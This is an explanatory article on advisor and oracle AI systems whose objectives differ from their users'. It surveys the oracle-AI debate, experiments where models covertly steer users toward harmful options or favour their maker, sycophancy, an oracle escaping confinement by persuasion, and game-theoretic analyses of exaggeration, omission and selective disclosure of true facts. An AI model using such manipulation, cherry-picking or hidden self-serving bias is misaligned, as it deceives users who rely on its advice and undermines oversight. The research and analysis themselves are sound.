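# How oracle and advisor AI systems fail when their goals differ from their users' goals

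## What is an oracle or advisor AI, and how can its goals differ from its user's?

An oracle AI is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. A person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long discussed this design as a way to use such a system without letting it act. Advisors are a broader category that includes any AI system that recommends or informs while a person makes the decision, such as a route planner or a chatbot that people consult about their health or savings. Many of those chatbots can also browse the web or run code, so few of them are oracles in the strict sense. An agent carries out what it decides. For example, an agent managing someone's savings would buy a fund, while an advisor would only recommend one.

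Every such system has an objective, meaning whatever its behaviour tends to maximise, even if its makers intended something else. Having an objective doesn't imply consciousness or intention. An advisor "wants" a decision only in the sense that the decision serves its objective better than the alternatives do. A more capable advisor is better for the user if its objective matches the user's interests, but otherwise it can use some of that capability to slant, select or time what it tells the user.

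Suppose a patient with chronic pain asks an AI whether to take a new drug, and at what dose. In trials, 10 in 100 patients on the drug got clear relief and 1 in 100 suffered liver damage, while 5 in 100 patients on a placebo got clear relief. The AI has processed all of those trials, but the patient hasn't read any of them. The AI has no direct power over what happens, because the patient decides whether to take the drug, but that decision will be about as good as the AI's answer, which the patient can't easily check.

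### Why answering questions looked safer

The LessWrong forum's reference page *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept reinventing the idea. The main early study, *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reviewed the available methods of control and cautiously concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims by itself. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) notes that Bostrom's oracle could be a tool without goals or a full rational agent that can act only through its answers.

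An oracle is attractive partly because a system without hands or a factory has fewer ways to do damage. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 study, argues that its builders also have far less to specify. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each would have to give it their own values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. The argument is good but incomplete, because accuracy rules out false answers without determining which true ones the oracle should give. The patient could hear a dozen true things about the drug that point to different decisions.

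Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that answering questions requires goals, though people imagine it doesn't. To answer a hard question, a system must decide what to find out and then pick one reply from an enormous number of possible replies, so it is already optimising for something.

In a 2012 argument reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, held that this discussion had started from the wrong picture of advanced AI and that the default should be a "tool AI". A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed body of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation but then executes the action. Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It does not maximise any quantity that depends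 on what the driver believes, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary.

The main reply, Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), focused on the summary the system gives its user. A driver can read a map, but nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence that it will yield a protein that cures cancer, so somebody has to define what counts as a good explanation, and the obvious criteria all fail. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with accuracy using a commenter's example, in which a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is near and certain, and the despairing user commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. If the system is instead rewarded for good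 outcomes, it may tell users something false because believing it leads them to outcomes that its criterion favors. If it is rewarded for the user's happiness, it has a reason to steer them towards drugs. Armstrong reached much the same conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012), arguing that the criterion for a good summary plays the role that a goal plays in an agent, and that a badly chosen criterion is just as dangerous as a badly chosen goal.

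Who was right depends on how the system produces its summary. Karnofsky's argument holds for a program that prints its scores by a fixed rule, because nothing in such a program responds to the reader. But the argument requires the calculation and the report to be separate steps, and a modern language model doesn't separate them. One network writes the whole answer, and developers have adjusted it according to how people or other models rated its earlier answers, so the training optimises the report itself.

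### What a person in the loop can catch

Leaving the decision to a person helps. The patient will refuse an absurd dose, and Armstrong points out that a tool could never get far with a plan whose early steps plainly horrify the people carrying it out. The problem is that some of the plans people don't want to stop only look good.

A person can veto only what they notice. Grace argues that when an AI system previews its plan, the preview can show only a small part of the future, so the user will spot a disastrous detail only if the system draws attention to it. To do that, the system must have identified the detail and predicted that the user might object. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that they lose the skill to check, like drivers who follow satellite navigation. Branwen also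 expects competition to remove people from the process because their review slows it down. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, faster software can at most double the speed.

Experimental evidence suggests that people fail to notice when an AI advisor's goals differ from their own. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 233 participants rated four options in a hypothetical situation, discussed it with an AI, and then rated the options again. One option was sound and three were harmful. Some participants got a neutral advisor, and others got one instructed to push a harmful option covertly. In emotional situations, such as a conflict with someone close, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative advisor and 12.8% with the neutral one.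 The hidden objective was enough to produce this effect, and giving the advisor a list of established psychological tactics as well made no real difference (41.5%). In these situations, 86.4% of participants with the manipulative advisor called it helpful, almost the same as for the neutral one. Because the researchers gave the advisor its hidden objective, the trial measures how easily people are manipulated but not how often ordinary chatbots try to manipulate them.

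People resist an advisor's influence much better when they know its objective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 participants sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw on-screen warnings about the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards its objective. So users can act as a check on an advisor, but in this study they did so because something outside the conversation exposed the objective.

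### Where the difference comes from

An advisor's goals can differ from its user's even if nobody intended to build a treacherous one. The most familiar cause is money. If a drug's manufacturer pays for a patient's health app, the app's operator earns more when the patient agrees to take the drug, and can instruct the model to encourage that. A model can also favor its maker's interests without any known instruction to do so. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

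Training that rewards approval is another reason an advisor's goals can differ from its user's. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a patient hoping for good news may well rate a hopeful answer higher. Enough ratings like that teach a model sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Rewarding the AI for accurate predictions may fix this mismatch in goals for most questions, but a forecast can cause what it predicts. If the AI tells a patient that people in their position usually abandon the treatment, and the patient gets discouraged and abandons it, the forecast still counts as correct.

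Models also learn values in training that may be unrelated to their maker's profits, and some of these are admirable. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause, although the researchers had asked for the most accurate figure. They call this value leakage, and describe it as covert when the model does not disclose it. Similarly, a model that has learned to be cautious could overstate the risk to the liver when advising the patient.

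The most alarming possibility is a hidden goal that runs against users' interests, such as gaining influence or escaping control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes how an oracle with such a goal could use text alone to exploit its keepers' hopes and rivalries, supply brilliant technology with a concealed flaw, or become so useful that no one dares to switch it off. Such a system might give a patient excellent advice for years because it benefits from being trusted. The paper supports its claim that talk is enough with a role-play in which Yudkowsky, as the confined AI, persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release it, though they stood to earn $10 by refusing. Five people with $10 at stake are thin support for a claim about superintelligence, but the result does show that argument can sway people who intend to refuse.

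"Imperfectly aligned" covers this entire range. Economists who model advice define the bias, *b*, as the distance between the decision the advisor wants and the one that is best for the user. If 20 milligrams is the right dose for the patient but 22 best serves the sponsored app's goal, then *b* is 2 milligrams. A hostile system might aim for a dose that no patient would knowingly accept. Betley and colleagues describe the biases they found as often small. When a bias is small, each answer sits well within the range of reasonable opinion, so the bias shows up only across many answers, not in a single conversation. Even a hostile oracle can be useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which is true of many mathematical puzzles but rarely of medical advice.

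### Deception, manipulation and honest error

An advisor deceives when it causes a false belief that serves its objective. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this, and the advisor could use any of them when telling the patient about the drug. It can fabricate, by asserting that no trial has found serious side effects. It can omit, by describing the pain relief and leaving out the liver damage. It can also use pragmatic distortion, which is a technically true statement that misleads through framing, emphasis or implication. For example, it can tell the patient that the drug doubles the chance of relief. This is true, since the chance rises from 5 in 100 to 10 in 100, but most people who hear it will picture something much better than five extra successes per hundred.

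Researchers have studied these forms unevenly. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion without focusing on it. This is partly because fabrication is the easiest to test. A tester can check a false claim against the facts, but catching an omission requires deciding what the advisor should have mentioned, and catching a distortion requires judging what a listener would infer. A model that scores well on truthfulness may therefore have been tested only for fabrication.

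Manipulation is choosing an answer for its effect on what people do rather than for its truth or usefulness to them. It overlaps with deception but doesn't require a false belief. For example, an advisor manipulates a patient if it brings up an accurate but frightening statistic just as the patient hesitates, because fear makes patients more likely to buy. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and contrast it with persuasion, which can work through reasons a person can weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, and measures how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how well it succeeds.

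An honest error can look identical to any of these, but it is different. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and simply be producing a plausible sentence. It may have the facts but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues count all three as deception because their definition covers any output that systematically creates false beliefs. The narrower definition excludes the first case because the falsehood serves no objective. It includes the second, even if the model never represents the user's beliefs, because the model's behaviour in that case tends to maximise approval.

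Changing the advisor's incentive can sometimes distinguish these cases, though reading the answer cannot. An honest mistake about the drug should stay the same whoever sponsors the app, whereas a self-serving one should change with the sponsor. Betley and colleagues used this logic when they swapped one company's name for another and kept the rest of the question the same. This test requires many runs of the same question, and it can miss a bias that is present in every version tried. The patient can't run it because they have only one answer from one advisor.

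## How much can a user learn from an advisor who wants a slightly different decision?

A patient who knows that an app's sponsor profits from higher doses can try to correct for this by assuming every recommended dose is a bit too high. Whether this works depends on how the advisor responds when it expects the correction. The standard economic analysis of this problem is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which studies cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot check.

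In the simplest version of their model, the best decision for the user is a number between 0 and 1, called the state, and every value is equally likely. The advisor sees the state and sends a message. The user sees only the message and chooses an action, which is also a number. The user's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state, while the advisor's loss is the squared distance between the action and a point *b* above the state. Both sides know these rules and the size of *b*. In the patient's case, the scale runs from 0 to 100 milligrams of the drug, so *b* = 0.12 means the advisor wants a dose 12 milligrams above the right one.

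### Why exact reports break down

If the right dose is 20 milligrams and the patient believes every number, the advisor gets the 32 milligrams it wants by reporting 32. A patient who expects this will subtract 12 from every report, but then the advisor will report 44 instead. Any other way of reading exact reports has the same problem, because if each message identified a single dose, the advisor would gain by sending the message for a dose 12 milligrams higher. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so full honesty is not an equilibrium for any *b* above zero.

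An advisor that wants a slightly different decision can still have reason to tell the truth if its messages are coarse. Suppose it says only whether the right dose is below or above 26 milligrams. A patient who hears "low" takes the middle of the lower range, 13 milligrams, and one who hears "high" takes the middle of the upper range, 63. When the right dose is 20, the advisor would like the patient to take 32. Its message can lead only to 13 or 63, and 13 is closer, so it truthfully says "low". When the right dose is 30, it would like 42, which is closer to 63, so it truthfully says "high". When the right dose is exactly 26, it would like 38, which is 25 milligrams from either option, so it has no preference between the two messages.

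This indifference at the boundary determines where the boundaries can lie. Take two neighbouring intervals, one running from *s* to *t* and the next from *t* to *u*. The user responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the two actions are (*s* + *t*)/2 and (*t* + *u*)/2. An advisor that sees the state *t* wants the action *t* + *b*, and it is indifferent only if that lies halfway between the two actions:

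*t* + *b* = (*s* + 2*t* + *u*)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

*u* − *t* = (*t* − *s*) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals, the first of length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this total has to equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N*(*N* − 1) must be smaller than 1/(2*b*). The largest *N* that meets this condition is

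*N* = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For *b* = 0.12 the expression inside the brackets is about 1.6, so there can be two intervals, and the first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26.

The user's average squared error within an interval is the interval's length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each interval by its probability gives an expected loss of (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, when *b* is 0.12. A user with no advice would choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

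| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

Because the intervals widen towards the top, an advisor that wants higher doses can be precise only when it recommends a low one, against its own interest. At *b* = 0.04, its top message covers everything from 51 to 100 milligrams.

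These are upper limits. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, including a "babbling" equilibrium in which the user ignores the advisor, so the advisor has no reason to say anything useful. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best with the largest number of intervals, and that the user then does better the closer the two sides' preferences are. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist, and the theorem still holds.

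### What a small disagreement costs

The model predicts that a biased advisor will be vague rather than lie successfully. A patient who hears "high" is told something true and draws the right conclusion from it, but one who needs 30 milligrams still takes 63.

The advisor also loses from this. At *b* = 0.12, its expected loss is about 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the patient always knew the right dose. It would gain by committing in advance to report exactly what it sees. If it can't commit, it will have a reason to exaggerate once it has seen the state, and the patient knows this.

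The user's loss is also surprisingly large when the disagreement is small. In the earlier example, the right dose was 20 milligrams, but 22 best served the sponsored app's goal. On a scale of 100 milligrams that is *b* = 0.02, which allows five intervals, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. The patient learns only that the dose should be between 16 and 36, and takes 26. Averaged over all possible doses, the typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is about 8 milligrams, four times the disagreement. For small biases, the user's expected loss is close to *b*/3, whereas a user who always took the advisor's preferred action would lose only *b*².

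So most of the damage comes from the user's justified suspicion, and a user who knew the bias was slight might do better to follow the advice than to second-guess it. But the patient in the model can't commit to following it, because on hearing "22" they would always rather take 20, and the advisor would expect them to. Real users also rarely know that a bias is slight.

These limits apply to a single advisor whose statements nobody can check. They change if the advisor can prove what it says, or if the user can also consult an advisor with the opposite bias.

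### Language models in the advisor's seat

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as advisors. Each prompt gave the model a state, a value of *b* and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message without explanation. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some said that accurate and honest communication was important. The experiments used the same 200 states throughout and made 39,569 model calls, including those for several later variations. A statistical program, called a decoder, played the user. It learned from other messages in the same batch which states went with which messages, then acted on its best estimate of the state.

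To measure how much the messages conveyed, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bins and scored how well the decoder's action identified the bin containing the state, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). At biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the models averaged 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82, while the most informative equilibrium would score 0.53, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.18. The models conveyed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at the largest bias they still scored about 4.5 times as high as the most informative equilibrium.

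The models reported the true value plus their bias, *b*. For example, if the right dose is 20 milligrams, expressed as 0.20, and *b* is 0.12, a typical model would answer "0.32". At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of the true value plus *b*. Emphasising honesty or payoff in the prompt made almost no difference.

It is hard to call this truthful, because the theory predicts vague but true statements, and the models gave precise numbers that were false if read as reports of the state. A user who knows the rule can subtract the bias and recover the exact state, as the decoder did, so exaggerating gave the models no advantage. But the decoder had seen many other messages paired with the true states. A patient with one answer and no idea of the sponsor's interest would take 32 milligrams, which is what the advisor wants. The high scores show that the messages contain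 the information, but an ordinary reader might not be able to extract it. A bare "0.32" could also be a recommendation rather than a claim about the state, and the prompts ruled out any explanation that would have settled which.

Some of the models could produce the theoretical answer when told how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) almost never did. At *b* = 0.01, the hint made the four reasoning models' messages less informative, taking them from nearly full disclosure to about the equilibrium level.

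It is less clear whether the reasoning models worked out the intervals themselves. As a check, the researchers gave them a false number of intervals, one that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 typically used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have computed the intervals in the earlier test, or it may have applied a textbook formula to whatever number it received.

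Following the theory also didn't help the models. The hint raised their own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to a user who reasons strategically, but this decoder adapted to whatever the models said, so vagueness only added error. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show what these models would do if being vague benefited them.

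The original decoder misinterpreted some messages. It took the first number in each message and put all of these numbers on one scale, which worked for "0.32" but turned "Interval 7" into 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" into 0.51. In one condition, GPT-5.5 named the exact theoretical intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder counted only two intervals and gave an informativeness of 0.17. A corrected decoder, which handled each type of message separately, counted six intervals and gave 0.54. The percentages above don't depend on any decoder, because the researchers got them by searching the text of the messages for correct intervals. They excluded Llama-3.3-70B from the averages because it broke the required format in 16.4% of its outputs, above the 10% limit they had set in advance.

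### People reveal too much as well

Human subjects also tell each other more than theory predicts. In Cai and Wang's (2003) *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender wanted the action to be higher by a fixed amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 in different sessions. Messages became less informative as this amount grew, and average earnings were close to what theory predicts. But when the amount was 4, messages still carried information, although in theory they should have carried none. After the message "5", the true number averaged 3.25, whereas an empty message would have left the average at 5. The senders were exaggerating, but their messages still revealed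 a lot. In a session of 31 rounds, the subjects showed no clear movement towards equilibrium.

Cai and Wang explain this by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes the message. A sender one step more sophisticated expects to be believed, so it names the action it wants, which is the true value plus the bias. A receiver at that level subtracts the bias. They could classify about 75% of their subjects this way. The language models usually send the message that would work best on a receiver who believes everything.

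The format of these games might have encouraged exaggeration, because it is awkward to be vague when the only possible message is a number. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 subjects. Some senders chose a number on a slider and others could type whatever they liked. The researchers expected free text to bring behaviour closer to the theory, but it moved behaviour further away. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. About 72% of the typed messages were precise, and only 4% named an interval, the kind of message the theory predicts. Several senders gave a number and then pleaded for a different one ("Your target is 75, but can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee"), which the model does not allow for.

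One possible reason for this candour is that people dislike lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this dislike to the Crawford–Sobel model as a penalty for making false statements, and economists have used such penalties to explain why senders reveal more than the original model predicts. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found that the dislike of lying explains less than it seems to. Their subjects played in teams of two and had to exchange opinions on how to play, so the researchers could read their reasoning. The vast majority of truthful messages about private information were the best choice given what the senders believed about the receivers, even though those beliefs were often wrong. Subjects' truthfulness in a solitary reporting task was a poor predictor of their truthfulness in the game. Their candour therefore depended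 mostly on what they expected the other player to do, and it could disappear if those expectations changed. The language models' candour could be equally fragile, since revealing the state was also the profitable choice in their game.

### From the game to real advice

The language models in the benchmark hadn't trained on this game. An advisor that learns from its own payoffs might behave differently, but two simulations with much simpler learning algorithms produced different results. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had one algorithm learn to advise while another learned to respond. The pair settled into equilibrium play, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) instead paired a learning advisor with a user who always knows the advisor's current strategy and responds to it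 optimally. In their simulations, the advisor's strategy never stabilized unless the bias was negligible. The advisor used the same message for all high states and nearly separate messages for lower states, but the meanings of those separate messages drifted because in each lower state it learned to send a message previously used for a higher one. The user kept adjusting to this inflation, and both sides did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

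That good result depends on the user adapting at least as fast as the advisor. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the user adapts more slowly, the messages may become more extreme and less informative. A slower user seems more realistic, at least for a patient who consults an app a few times a year while its developer retrains it on data from all its users.

Unlike the user in the game, the patient also doesn't know *b*. If the app might be neutral or might have a bias of 12 milligrams, a recommendation of 32 could mean that the right dose is 32 or 20, and subtracting 12 would be a mistake if the app is neutral. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, most people found a manipulative advisor helpful, which suggests that many users wouldn't think of subtracting anything. The theoretical limits on what a user can learn are therefore most relevant to people who know the advisor has a stake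 in their decision, such as a buyer listening to a salesperson. For a trusting user, the more immediate danger is precise exaggeration like the language models produced.

Real advice also involves more than one number. An advisor on a drug chooses which trials to mention, how to describe the risks and when to stop, so an advisor that behaves well in the numerical game may not do so when giving real advice. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested eighteen models in customer-service conversations where the company's interests conflicted with the customer's. It first checked that each model knew what the customer was entitled to, so ignorance could not explain a false answer. Some deception occurred without any instruction to deceive, and the amount varied substantially between model families and areas of service.

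## How can an advisor mislead a user while saying only true things?

The cheap-talk models assume nobody can check what the advisor says, but many of the facts an advisor reports can be checked. A patient's doctor, for example, can look up a trial and see whether it found any benefit. An advisor that expects such checks has to avoid false statements, but it can still mislead through selective disclosure, which means reporting only the facts that favour the decision it wants.

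Suppose ten small trials have tested a treatment for the patient's pain. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.7 if the treatment is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and before hearing any results the patient thinks the two are equally likely. Five trials succeeded and five failed. The advisor, whose sponsor sells the treatment, accurately describes three of the successes and doesn't mention the other seven trials.

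### What three successes are worth

A patient who takes the three trials for a random sample will compare how likely three successes in a row are in each case. The chance is 0.7³ = 0.343 if the treatment is good and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it is bad, so the probability that it is good is

0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064) = 0.84

The full record points the other way. Each success multiplies the odds that the treatment is good by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Five of each give odds of (1.75 × 0.5)⁵ = 0.51 to 1, so the probability is

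0.51 / (0.51 + 1) = 0.34

The advisor has therefore turned evidence against the treatment into strong evidence for it without saying anything false.

Now suppose the patient knows that there were ten trials and that this advisor always shows the best three. Three successes will then appear whenever at least three of the ten trials succeeded. The chance of that is 0.998 for a good treatment and 0.833 for a bad one, so the probability is

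0.998 / (0.998 + 0.833) = 0.55

This patient's reasoning is correct, and over many such answers 55% of the treatments will be good. But the patient has still lost most of the information in the trials. Suppose they accept any treatment that is more likely good than bad. If they saw all ten results, they would accept 17% of bad treatments, because a bad treatment rarely succeeds in six or more trials. If they saw only the best three, they would accept 83% of them.

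### Why silence ought to count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that this kind of concealment should fail. Suppose the advisor knows how many patients in 100 get relief, and that 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are equally likely. It can prove the figure or stay silent, and it wants the patient to expect as much relief as possible. If the patient responds to silence by expecting the average, 30, an advisor with 40 or 50 does better by showing its figure. Silence then means 10, 20 or 30, which average 20, so an advisor with 30 will show its figure too. That lowers the average to 15, so an advisor with 20 does the same. Only an advisor with 10 has nothing to gain by showing its figure, so its silence reveals it.

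Economists call this unravelling. It works however biased the advisor is, whereas in the cheap-talk model a large enough bias ends all communication. But it requires the patient to know that the advisor has a figure, and the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that concealment can survive when the user is unsure of this. Suppose that half the time nobody has measured the relief rate. An advisor with 10 or 20 can then hide among those that have nothing to report. Silence comes from an uninformed advisor with probability 0.5 and from one hiding 10 or 20 with probability 0.1 each, so the patient should expect

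(0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20) / 0.7 = 26

This is better than 20, so the advisor with 20 stays silent, while one with 30 still speaks. A patient whose AI doesn't mention long-term side effects has the same problem, because the patient can't tell whether the AI left out a finding or nobody has studied those effects.

Unravelling also fails if the user doesn't infer that withheld information is unfavourable. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a laboratory game disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

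Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, measured this mistake with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. A sender saw its color and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in a yellow urn these percentages were reversed. The sender could show some of the balls to a receiver, who then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more for higher ones.

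Senders who drew a single ball and could show it did so 66% of the time. In theory, only a sender with a D should ever hide it, so the rate should have been at least 78%. Receivers who saw nothing gave probabilities about 10 percentage points too high, given how senders actually behaved, compared with 5 points for receivers who saw the ball. When senders drew three balls and could show all three, receivers who saw none overestimated by about 15 points.

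### When there is too much to show

An advisor that can't report everything has a good excuse for leaving things out. In other groups in the same experiment, senders drew 10 or 50 balls but could show no more than one or three. They filled at least 95% of the places allowed, mostly with the best balls they had. A rule that requires an advisor to cite three trials would therefore change little, because the advisor in the patient's case already cites three.

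This misleads more when a bad case can easily supply good-looking evidence. Three As out of three draws would make a red urn 99% likely. If the sender picked the best three of ten draws, three As would still make a red urn 93% likely, because ten draws from a yellow urn contain at least three As only 7% of the time. With fifty draws, a yellow urn produces them 89% of the time, and the probability of a red urn falls to 53%. The patient's ten trials resemble the fifty draws, since even a bad treatment will usually have three successes among them.

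The table gives the results for senders who could show up to three balls. The figures are correlations with the true colour, so 1 would mean the receiver could always tell the colour and 0 would mean the messages were useless.

| Balls drawn | Theory | Information in senders' messages | Information in receivers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

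Some selection can help the receiver, since the best three of ten balls conveyed more than three random ones. But with fifty draws to choose from, almost all the information is lost. An AI advisor is usually closer to the fifty-draw case, because a language model can select from a whole medical literature to write an answer of a few paragraphs.

Receivers discounted selected evidence, but too little. After seeing a single A, they gave an average probability of 82% if the sender had drawn one ball and 64% if the sender had drawn fifty. Overall, answers in the fifty-ball group were about 10 points too high. Farina and colleagues can explain this pattern by assuming that some receivers reason correctly while others take what they see at face value, like the patient who arrives at 84%. The receivers also knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas a patient rarely knows how many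 trials exist and so can't tell whether three successes should raise their estimate to 84%, to 55% or not at all.

In the fifty-ball group, the senders' messages carried more information than theory predicts because some senders refused to mislead. About 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. They averaged 51 points a round, while those who always showed their best balls averaged 65. Training an AI on that payoff would presumably remove any such reluctance to mislead.

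### Persuading someone who knows the rule

In these games, the advisor picks from existing evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies what an advisor can achieve by designing the evidence, even when the user knows the design and reasons perfectly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and knows that 30 in 100 defendants are guilty. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30. The prosecutor gets more convictions by designing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that a defendant with this result is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the model assumes that she convicts at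 even odds. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict for 70 of 100 defendants (30 guilty and 40 innocent), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without one.

The result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance, the judge sees that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the findings, whatever they are. A prosecutor who could fake the findings would report guilt every time, so the judge would ignore the reports.

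An AI advisor only partly meets this assumption. Its developer decides how it reports before the patient asks anything, and the advisor can't abandon its training because one trial turned out badly. But the patient doesn't know the reporting rule, as the judge in the persuasion model does. The developer can also change the rule with an update or a hidden instruction without telling anyone. And if training rewards every answer that produces a sale, the advisor will learn to favour the treatment in each case separately, like a prosecutor who can't commit to a reporting rule. The persuasion model fits best when an advisor's habits are stable and well known, for instance because an independent body tests them and publishes the results.

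Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same if the sender instead commits by publicly choosing how much to find out, and then reveals as much of its findings as it likes, provided others can verify what it reveals. A drug company that announces the design of its trials before running them is roughly in that position.

Sometimes the advisor doesn't need commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) changes the courtroom example so that guilt ranges from 0% to 100%, with every level equally likely, and the judge wants to convict anyone at least 70% guilty. The prosecutor knows the level and can make any true statement about it, however vague. The prosecutor says "at least 40%" if the level is 40% or more, and "below 40%" otherwise. Half of the defendants in the upper group are at least 70% guilty, so the judge convicts the whole group, which is again 60 in 100 defendants.

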